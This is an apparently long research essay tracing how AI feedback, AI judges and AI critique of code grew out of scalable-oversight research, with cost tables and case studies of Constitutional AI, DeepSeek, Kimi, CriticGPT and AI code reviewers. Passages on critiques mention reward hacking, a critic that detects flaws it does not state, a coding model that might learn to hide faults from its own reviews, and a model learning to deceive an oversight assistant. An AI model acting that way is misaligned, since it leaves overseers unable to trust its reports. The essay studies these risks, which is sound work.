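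Prices for human labels vary at least as much. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with human labellers and about $0.001 with GPT-5.2. Lambert puts a human preference label at anywhere from $1 to more than $10. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, based on what an earlier Anthropic project paid crowdworkers. Its AI labels cost about a cent each, even though the model judged every pair 32 times and the majority decided. A single judgement per pair would have cost about $33 for all 105,882 pairs.

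| Estimate for 100,000 labels | People | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries, 2023 prices | $67,000 | $5,700 |
| Same summaries, 2026 prices for Claude models | $67,000 (2023 price) | $23 to $1,816 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, short comments | $8,300 | About $100 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpful replies | $130,000 | About $1,000 |
| Lambert, preference labels in general | $100,000 to over $1 million | Under $1,000 |

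The saving is large on every row, but a model may also learn less from a cheap label. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human and AI-generated data bought with equal budgets. AI-generated data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, while the same money bought too few human examples to help much. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models became more helpful than they did with AI-generated data at any budget, but human data never matched AI-generated data on summaries.

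AI-generated data also stopped helping. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the extra examples added little because they all came from one small model and one labeller. Their experiment suggests that a developer can soon stop benefiting from buying more cheap labels of the same kind. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because AI also wrote the conversations and answers and judged the results.

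A developer who trains a reward model pays for the labels once, but one who uses an AI judge directly during reinforcement learning pays to score every answer the model produces. A rubric multiplies that cost if the judge checks each criterion separately. The medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues built has about 20,000 prompts. With 16 answers per prompt and at least seven criteria per answer, one pass would take more than 2.2 million separate verdicts. Judging can still be cheap on a small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judging cost of about $12 for 50 training steps on roughly 320 prompts, with an average of seven criteria each.

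### The costs that remain

Someone still has to supply the prompts. For Constitutional AI, people wrote more than 177,000 harmful and ordinary prompts. A model can generate more, but developers need enough real ones to know what their users ask.

The labeller's instructions also need testing against human labels. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task for this. Adding eight worked examples to their detailed instructions for labelling summaries cut agreement with people from 77% to 70%. Small differences in agreement also affected the finished model. Evaluators compared summaries from a model trained on labels that matched people's 78% of the time with summaries from one trained on labels that matched 76% of the time, and preferred the first model's in 59% of comparisons.

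Once labelling is under way, a developer can have people check a random sample of the AI labels. If they agree with about three-quarters of them, a sample of about 1,800 gives the agreement rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. At $0.67 per check, that costs about $1,200, however many labels there are in total. Covering more subjects requires a larger sample, because the labeller can be usually wrong on one subject and still have a good average. Auditing ten subjects to the same standard would cost about $12,000, several times the cost of all the Fable labels in the short-answer example.

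Developers also need new human judgments to test finished models. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human comparisons to evaluate their assistants, about one for every ten AI labels they had used in training. Old labels would have been a poor substitute because they rewarded evasive replies, which Anthropic no longer wanted. Developers who reuse a test set and keep choosing whatever scores best on it also gradually fit their models to that set.

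All these checks cost more on tasks that only experts can judge. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard for preference labels in fields such as medicine and law.

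## Which methods developers use, and where they came from

Seven large developers have described using AI judgement somewhere in training the models that they release or use. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, explain their reward systems in some detail, DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Moonshot AI in *Kimi K2* and *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, has summarised what changed in DeepSeek V4. Anthropic described its current practice in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for its Claude models. The information on the other four comes from two OpenAI papers from 2024 and from accounts that Google, Meta and Alibaba gave of Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen3 in 2025.

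| Developer | How AI judgement enters training | What the AI judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude ranks possible answers and writes training examples, guided by the constitution | Values and conduct in conversation | Anthropic's 2026 announcement |
| OpenAI | A model checks answers against written safety rules, which affects the reward | Answers to risky requests | OpenAI's 2024 papers |
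| Google | A model grades answers by rubric, alongside a reward model trained on human preferences | Open-ended answers, including sensitive ones | Gemini 2.5 report |
| Meta | Llama models pick out easy training examples, which Meta drops | Examples for fine-tuning | Llama 4 announcement |
| DeepSeek | V3 votes on its own answers; V4 uses a generative reward model | Open-ended questions and hard-to-check tasks | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*; Kili Technology |
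| Alibaba | A model scores answers against a reference answer | General questions with a known answer | Qwen3 report |
| Moonshot | K2 compares its own answers by rubric; K2.5 uses generative reward models | Chat, and later coding, search and other agent work | Moonshot AI; *Kimi K2.5* |

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning as well as a score.

DeepSeek uses mechanical checks wherever it can, because a model cannot easily exploit them. V3 had to put the final answer to some maths problems in a set format so that a program could compare it with the known result, and DeepSeek ran code against tests. An AI judge assessed the rest, looking for a match when a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, and judging quality when there was no known answer, as in creative writing. Moonshot makes the same distinction and gives writing a research report as its example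 of a task without a mechanical check. A person can still judge most of this work, although judging a research report properly may take an expert some time.

The table shows what developers chose to publish, which may differ from what they do now. Most of its entries describe models that newer ones have replaced, and Moonshot has since moved to the far larger model described in *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek does not report how much of V3's reward came from each kind of judge. Meta's entry is the weakest evidence of AI feedback, because the Llama judges selected training examples rather than scoring the new model's answers.

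Brief descriptions of a model can also make it look as if the developer has disclosed less than it has. NVIDIA, which offers other companies' models on its platform, lists the labelling of training data as "Undisclosed" for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, even though Moonshot has published several paragraphs on how it rewarded Kimi K2.5.

### Four tests of descent

One can judge whether these methods came from oversight research by what a developer cites, who did the work, how the method operates and whether it would have appeared anyway, but each of these can mislead.

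A citation is good evidence of a method's origin when it appears at the step where the developer used the method. An entry in a long bibliography is much weaker evidence. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, lists both Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback, a data set that grew out of efforts to train open models cheaply. This shows that work from the two traditions is now cited together, but not which tradition the idea came from. Companies may also leave out work that influenced them.

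Researchers' job histories can show where a method came from when citations don't, as with Christiano's RLHF team at OpenAI. But developers can also adopt a published method without hiring its inventors, so a lack of shared staff is only weak evidence that the method came from elsewhere.

Similarity between a developer's method and earlier research is persuasive evidence of borrowing only if the shared part is distinctive. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, treats asking a language model which answer is better as the general idea and Constitutional AI as one way of instructing the model. Many people could have thought of the general idea, so a written set of principles that a model applies to its own answers is better evidence of borrowing because it is more specific.

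Oversight researchers may have been the first to develop a method that product teams would have built a few months later. In that case, the method still came from oversight research, but the research deserves less credit for it.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's use of a constitution easily passes the first three tests. Bai and colleagues start from the wish to have increasingly capable AI systems "supervise other AIs." Bai's co-authors include Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Sam Bowman, who had helped write the papers that defined scalable oversight. Anthropic then used the approach in its own products.

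The idea of AI labels is older than the 2022 paper. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls discussing at OpenAI whether models might predict human judgements well enough to make new human labels unnecessary. Amodei was his manager when that work began.

Anthropic's method has changed since 2022, when the constitution was a short list of principles. The 2026 version explains at length why Claude should act in certain ways, and Claude still uses it to rank answers. The present training clearly developed from the original method, but Anthropic has not published enough to show how closely it follows the original steps.

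### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek says it used "the constitutional AI approach" for general questions that no program can check, and it cites Bai and colleagues. V3 judged its own answers several times, and the vote across those judgments became feedback for training. DeepSeek could also steer V3's judgments by adding written principles. Anthropic had published the method two years earlier, so DeepSeek could adopt it without former Anthropic staff.

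DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. V3 averaged 87.0% with single judgements and 89.6% with a majority of six, slightly above the 88.7% that the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with single judgements. If each of V3's judgements had an independent 87% chance of being right, a majority of six, with ties settled at random, would be right about 98% of the time. Voting helped much less than that, so V3 must have repeated many of its mistakes from one vote to the next.

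To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek compares each answer with others to the same question:

Advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the best answer has an advantage of about 1.34 and the worst −1.34. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Adding two points to every reward would leave the advantages unchanged. The judge therefore only has to tell better answers from worse ones, which makes it easier to use a language model as the judge. A judge that favours one kind of answer, such as longer ones, would still distort the result.

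DeepSeek's method only partly resembles Constitutional AI. DeepSeek describes no stage in which V3 criticises and rewrites its answers, and it doesn't set out the principles it used. It also discusses the method under the heading "Self-Rewarding", a term that Meta researchers had made familiar through their own method. The passage cites only Bai and colleagues, but the heading suggests that DeepSeek was drawing on more than one line of research.

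DeepSeek says the method greatly improved V3 in subjective evaluations, but it published no comparison of the model trained with and without it. It did publish one for a different technique, training on answers from its reasoning model R1. An AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored V3 in the published results on open-ended questions, so they are poor evidence of how much people would have noticed the improvement.

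### Kimi K2's self-critique

Moonshot came up with something very similar for Kimi K2, released in 2025. For open-ended prompts, the training works like this:

1. K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
2. K2, now acting as a critic, compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. The ranking becomes the reward, and K2 learns to write answers that its critic prefers.
4. Meanwhile, the critic keeps learning from tasks with mechanically checkable answers.

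Some of the rubrics express what Moonshot considers its assistant's basic values, such as clarity and natural conversation. Others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote more for particular instructions. People also helped shape the critic, which first learned to judge from existing sets of preference labels.

A model that judges pairs of its own answers by written values looks a lot like the second stage of Constitutional AI, but Constitutional AI is not among Moonshot's 91 published references. Moonshot cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, but for a way to stop a model forgetting what it learned earlier. It cites research on models that learn from their own best answers when it describes using an AI judge to filter examples of agents at work. Its description of the self-critique reward has no citations.

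Moonshot's engineers may have arrived at the method independently, or the idea may have been so familiar by 2025 that nobody thought to credit it.

Step 4 is closer to the harder aim of scalable oversight than anything in the original Constitutional AI. Moonshot hopes that training a critic on problems with known answers will also make it a better judge of problems without them. But Moonshot used the critic for creative writing and general conversation, where people can usually judge the results themselves. Moonshot attributes broad improvements to the combined system, so the effect of this step is unclear.

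In *Kimi K2.5*, AI judges also score coding agents, search agents and agents that make finished products, often in addition to a mechanical check. The criteria include helpfulness, the right amount of detail and whether the product looks good. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model does not learn to satisfy just one. Customers care about these qualities, and a person could assess most of them by looking at the finished work.

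### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI was using an AI judge with written rules by March 2023, when it released GPT-4. A copy of the model read a request, an answer and a human-written rubric, then classified the answer, for instance as a proper refusal or one in the wrong style. The classification raised or lowered the reward.

OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards breaks the rules into simple statements, such as that an answer apologises or that it judges the user. A model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and a weighted sum adjusts the score from an ordinary reward model:

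Reward = ordinary score + w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …

Suppose, as an invented example, that an apology has a weight of 0.5 and judging the user has a weight of −1. A refusal with a 90% chance of containing an apology and an 80% chance of judging the user gains 0.45 points and loses 0.8, so its score falls by 0.35. A polite refusal that doesn't judge the user would score higher.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, also teaches the model the rules themselves. A model writes out its reasoning and an answer with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and a judge that can see the policy selects good examples. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall it. The same kind of judge then supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

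Both methods share the core of Constitutional AI, in which people write rules and a model judges answers by them. Both papers discuss Constitutional AI as earlier work and explain how their methods differ from it. But the dates make it hard to establish that the methods came directly from it. GPT-4 came out only three months after the Constitutional AI paper, and OpenAI had spent the six months before the release making it safer, so OpenAI and Anthropic were probably working on the problem at the same time.

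Another possible source is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from September 2022 that learned from people who judged its answers against written rules. Amelia Glaese, who led that work, later moved to OpenAI and co-wrote the paper on deliberative alignment. OpenAI's methods clearly came out of safety research, but probably not from one paper.

### The line from evaluation and synthetic data

Other researchers needed AI judges simply because there were many new chatbots by 2023, and paying people to compare them all was slow. MT-Bench, from a group led by researchers at Berkeley, used GPT-4 to judge chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. AlpacaEval, from Stanford, used a model to compare each chatbot's answers with a reference model's and reported how often the chatbot won.

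*Reward Engine* (2026), which builds rewards for AI agents, cites the MT-Bench paper when it introduces AI judges. The citation makes sense because a judge that picks the better of two answers for a leaderboard has already produced a preference label, so a developer only needs to save the verdicts and train on them.

UltraFeedback did much the same on a large scale later in 2023. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, which gave developers without a large labelling budget data to train on. Its full title refers to improving language models with "scaled AI feedback", and Constitutional AI had introduced the term "AI feedback" in its own title ten months earlier. The researchers had practical aims, but their work was connected to alignment research.

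"Self-Rewarding Language Models", a January 2024 paper from Meta and New York University, used no outside judge. A version of Llama 2 wrote several answers, scored them itself and trained on the contrast between its best and worst, then repeated the process. The paper's opening argument is that superhuman AI will need superhuman feedback, which is close to the central concern of scalable oversight, but its experiments use everyday instructions.

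Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another model (its "teacher"), makes it even harder to trace where a method came from. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reusing V3's other fine-tuning examples for R1. Distillation can pass on a teacher's habits as well as its skills. When DeepSeek trained an earlier model on R1's reasoning, that model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became almost twice as long. A model might likewise pick up habits that its teacher learned from AI feedback, even if the model's own developer never used AI feedback.

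The line of work on evaluation also depended partly on oversight research. Evaluators could have thought of AI judges on their own, but the judge they chose, GPT-4, had been trained with RLHF, a method from oversight research. That training probably helped it judge answers as people would.

### Would these methods have arrived anyway?

The longest public argument about this question concerns RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that RLHF would have come anyway. As an example, he believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. A commenter replies that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. The commenter wants to see RLHF teams at other organisations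 with no connection to Christiano.

That would be a good test, but it is now almost impossible to run. DeepSeek and Moonshot have capable training teams, but they built them after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their methods.

Christiano thought that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating good answers. Another commenter pointed out that people had chosen those answers by rating the model's outputs. If so, both models learned from human feedback, and the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

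Christiano's main critic took Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, known as Sydney and notorious for hostile replies, as a sign of what a product without RLHF would be like. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not. The critic was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence. Still, RLHF could be very valuable to a company if it prevents a model's worst answers, even if it adds little to the average one.

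One reader argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it could have had no effect, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most science has its effect this way. The disagreement is then about timing. Christiano's rough estimate was that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while his main critic's, also rough, was eight to 16 weeks.

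Christiano finds another argument against his work more compelling. Debate and the other methods that RLHF was meant to prepare for mostly did not work well with GPT-3, and he says his estimate of the model size they would need was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF until someone needed it, and meanwhile studied approaches that worked on smaller models.

There is a stronger case that AI feedback would have arrived anyway, because it is a cheap and easy change to an existing RLHF system. MT-Bench appeared six months after Constitutional AI, and UltraFeedback four months after that. If those projects would have gone ahead regardless, Anthropic brought AI feedback forward by less than a year. UltraFeedback's title is a reason to doubt that the project would have taken the same form without Constitutional AI. Written principles might also have taken longer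 to catch on, although companies already had content policies they could have given to an AI judge.

### How much of current practice descends from oversight research

Anthropic's training with a constitution clearly comes from oversight research. So does DeepSeek-V3's self-feedback, since DeepSeek names its source when describing that step. OpenAI's rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment come from oversight research in part. Safety researchers developed them, but it is uncertain how much the methods drew on Constitutional AI in particular, and their immediate purpose was to make models follow a company's safety policy.

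Moonshot has not published enough to show where its self-critique method came from. The origin of the AI judges that Google, Meta and Alibaba use is also unclear, since grading by rubric or against a reference answer could as easily have come from automatic evaluation as from oversight research. The optimists' first premise, that oversight researchers developed AI feedback, is therefore true of its earliest form and of some important later uses, but nobody can show that it holds for the whole industry.

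## AI critique as help for human reviewers

In most of the training methods described so far, an AI model's judgement replaces a person's. In assisted review, a model writes a critique for a person, who still makes the decision. Constitutional AI also used critiques, but gave them back to the model that had written the answer. Assisted review is probably the optimists' best single case, because researchers developed it for tasks that people struggle to judge, and companies now charge for a version of it.

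### Flaws in summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to find faults in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. In one example, the question was where a story about a quiet king is set. The answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game. The model learned by imitating critiques that labellers had written.

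In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Half worked alone, while the other half also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted labellers listed about 50% more flaws, although most of the extra ones were minor.

A longer list could mean only that labellers were accepting false critiques, so the researchers included summaries that people had written with a deliberately hidden flaw. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time and unassisted ones 27%. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the extra critiques were about as accurate as the rest.

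Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques covered all the flaws it could detect. They had the model choose between two of its own answers in two ways:

- The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate won.
- The model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the stated flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

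If a model's estimates of answer quality pick better answers than its critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it does not state. For summaries, the estimates did pick better answers, by about the same margin for small and large models. Results on simpler artificial tasks were mixed.

This gap is a problem for assisted review because a person can check only what the critique states. Part of the gap may have a harmless cause. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could guess from the writing style that an answer is poor without having found a specific fault.

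They also concede that the task is easy for people, taking them at most about ten minutes. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help people notice things they could have found by reading more carefully, but not that critiques help with a text the reader cannot understand.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved the idea to computer code. They worked on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and their model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that commented on code written by ChatGPT. They trained it with RLHF, using ratings of critiques:

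1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as if they had found it while reviewing.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code.
4. The ratings then serve as the preference labels for RLHF.

People who don't know what is wrong with a program may struggle to tell a correct critique from one that only sounds correct. A contractor who inserted a bug into the program knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

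McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that had helped train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years of Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time.

The evidence on ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But according to OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), 63% is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's. The figure is therefore doubtful evidence that the critic writes better critiques than people do.

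A critic that raises more problems catches more bugs but also invents more. OpenAI made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

Total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

In an invented example, a critique of two passages scores 2.0 and a critique of five passages scores 1.4. A bonus of 0.1 per passage ranks the shorter critique higher, by 2.2 to 1.9, while a bonus of 0.3 ranks the longer one higher, by 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

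Contractors also worked with CriticGPT, starting from its critique and deleting, editing or adding comments. These teams wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by removing bad comments, which they could only do if they could recognise them.

Another experiment used answers that one labeller had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and false but persuasive critiques may have misled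 some contractors. The result still suggests that ordinary labelling was missing real faults.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels to see whether it improved. They considered that the ideal test but found it too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was "beginning the work" of bringing models like CriticGPT into its labelling. By December 2025, it described CriticGPT as a system for simpler tasks that had not been suitable for practical deployment. It had built a different AI code reviewer by then, but did not report what had happened to the labelling plan.

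### Code review as a product

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues check before merging it into the shared code. OpenAI trained an AI reviewer for this job as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that research such as CriticGPT shaped their methods. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, so the product clearly grew out of oversight research.

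CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, whereas the newer reviewer can search a whole project and run programs. It also raises fewer doubtful points, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have the highest possible expected value:

Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct AI comment saves a human reviewer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The average saving is 48 − 10 − 3 = 35 minutes for a comment with an 80% chance of being correct, and 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes for one with a 20% chance, so the AI should leave the second comment out. With these invented figures, a comment is worth making only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

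OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses when training models to write code, accepting more false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. The product is therefore poor evidence about how well AI critique works as a training signal.

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking every pull request at OpenAI and more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. GitHub said in a 2026 post, cited by *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), that its Copilot reviewer had done 60 million reviews.

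Anthropic launched its own code review product in March 2026, announced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Several AI agents search a pull request for bugs, check each other's findings and rank what is left. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15–25, and a person still decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic says that 54% of its own pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16%. The increase shows that more reviewing takes place, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the comments are right.

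Anthropic said it built the product because each engineer was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, too much for colleagues to read closely. This is scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, in which human time is scarce. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had based the tool on customer and internal feedback, and its launch post does not mention oversight research. Software engineers had been automating parts of code review long before language models could do it, so not all of the market derives from CriticGPT.

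### How often developers act on the comments

OpenAI reports that its engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by its coding agent. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with human ones across 300 open-source projects. Their results vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

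| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments followed by a code change at OpenAI | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comment threads marked as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code that developers adopted | AI 16.6%, people 56.5% |

The middle row probably overstates how useful the comments were, because it counts resolved threads as successes, and a developer can resolve a thread without changing anything. Anthropic counts that same action as an error by its reviewer. It says engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, and it told VentureBeat that marking a finding as incorrect means resolving the comment without fixing the code.

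The 1% figure also leaves out false alarms that engineers ignore, which may be common. Cynthia and colleagues found that only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. They read 470 of these discussions. Developers defended the code as intentional in 112 and said the comment was wrong in 67, but in 114 they had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

Research that evaluates review comments directly finds many more false alarms than Anthropic reports, though it tests other tools. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT identified only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. About 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful.

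### Bugs that people missed

Acceptance rates don't measure how many bugs an AI reviewer misses. To measure that, researchers take bugs that developers have already fixed, find the pull requests that introduced them, and check whether an AI reviewer catches them. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this for 174 bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*. The best systems they tested, which used GPT-5.2 and a smaller related model, found about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the bugs, so a team could be happy with its comments and still have little protection from bugs.

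Newer models find many more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of them in its first five comments, while a model released five months earlier found 47.7%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

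About half of the open-source bugs got past human reviewers and were discovered only after the code was merged. Opus 5 found 64.2% of these. This is good evidence that AI critique can point out faults that competent people miss.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs, but they did not observe people using the model. They added the half that people had already caught to 64.2% of the other half, so the figure holds only if people would recognise every correct comment. In a controlled study they cite, expert developers who used AI reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Current models may help more, but people may still not act on the bugs a model finds.

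A later incident at Anthropic shows both the limits of AI review and the pace of its improvement. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published in April 2026, describes a bug that had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. When Anthropic re-examined the faulty pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

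### Could the reviewer have judged alone?

Code is an easy case for assisted review. Tests catch some mistakes, and others show up when the program fails. If a critique names the faulty line and an input that breaks it, a programmer can usually run that input to check the critique. The bug collections also depend on mistakes being detectable, because they contain only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

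Checking an AI reviewer's comments can be hard. Trębacz (2025), in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments and realising only after an hour's work that they were right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to assess comments on other people's code also found it difficult. People who are able to review code don't always do so. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and people often steered the AI agent instead of examining its code independently.

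In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI reviewer had found a possibly fatal error. Another said that an AI criticism seemed right but that they could not be certain without reading all the code. A third checked a criticism with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and so relied on one AI system to confirm the work of another.

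Better evidence would come from reviewers who cannot do the task alone, with experts grading the results, as in the medical group example. The test should include sound answers with false critiques attached, because a person who believes every critique will catch every flaw the critic catches but also reject the sound answers it wrongly criticizes. Assisted reviewers would have to make better decisions than the critic does alone. If they cannot, they are only passing on its verdict, which amounts to AI feedback. A further experiment could train one model on assisted judgements and another on unassisted ones, then ask experts to compare the two.

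The test should also include a critic that has an incentive not to report faults. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz warns that the model could learn to write code with faults that its own reviews miss. OpenAI looks for this by comparing how often developers act on review comments about AI-written and human-written code. It considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the comparison cannot reveal faults that neither the reviewer nor the developers notice.

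### Steinhardt's oversight assistants

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 paper that named the problem of scalable oversight, proposed in 2026 that this kind of help be extended from reviewing an AI system's work to overseeing the system itself. He argues that ordinary chatbots will not oversee AI better than people do until AI surpasses people in general, which would be too late. He therefore wants to train specialised "oversight assistants" on the large amounts of data that AI systems generate. CriticGPT offers some support for specialising, since McAleese and colleagues estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT does.

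Steinhardt's plan relies on tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One assistant from Transluce, the research lab he co-founded, searches for prompts that make a model behave badly, and an AI judge checks the results. Another describes what makes a neuron (a small unit inside a model) respond. A program can score the description by using it to predict the neuron's responses to new text. A specialised model with 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 at this task. Steinhardt would judge a finished assistant by whether its users could correctly answer questions about the system they were overseeing.

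One commenter asked how to train an assistant when problems are also hard to confirm, as with reward hacking subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt hopes that such problems will break down into simpler parts that people can verify. The commenter also worried that a model trained against an assistant's verdicts would learn to deceive it. Steinhardt expects a sufficiently powerful assistant to catch this, but he lists as an open problem how to evaluate assistants when human judgement is unreliable.

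## Safety reasons and cost reasons in the published papers

Researchers have given five main reasons for using AI feedback: supervising systems stronger than their supervisors, reducing harmful answers, cutting costs, changing a model's behaviour more quickly, and improving its performance. Anthropic's first paper on the subject included nearly all of them.

### Constitutional AI and Anthropic's leaflet

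Bai and colleagues list four motives for Constitutional AI. They wanted to study how AI could help supervise other AI, to stop their assistant dodging sensitive questions, and to make the principles behind its behaviour easier to see. They also wanted to avoid collecting new human labels every time they changed the training goal. They open their abstract by saying they want AI to supervise AI, and end it by promising "far fewer human labels".

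Bai and colleagues call their first motive "scaling supervision", and it covers both efficiency and safety. They argue that AI supervision may be more efficient, so that people can concentrate on a small amount of high-quality oversight. They also argue that AI already matches or beats people at some tasks, and that developers need methods for supervising such systems. For this second argument, they require that the supervisor's abilities grow in step with those of the system it supervises and that the supervisor stay aligned with human goals.

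Their experiments support the efficiency argument much better than the safety argument. Larger models labeled more accurately, which is relevant to the first condition, but only on questions that people had already answered. The researchers did not test whether a supervisor stays aligned.

They also warn that automated supervision could make decisions harder to follow, and that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people have not observed closely. They say their long-term aim is to make human supervision more effective, not to remove it.

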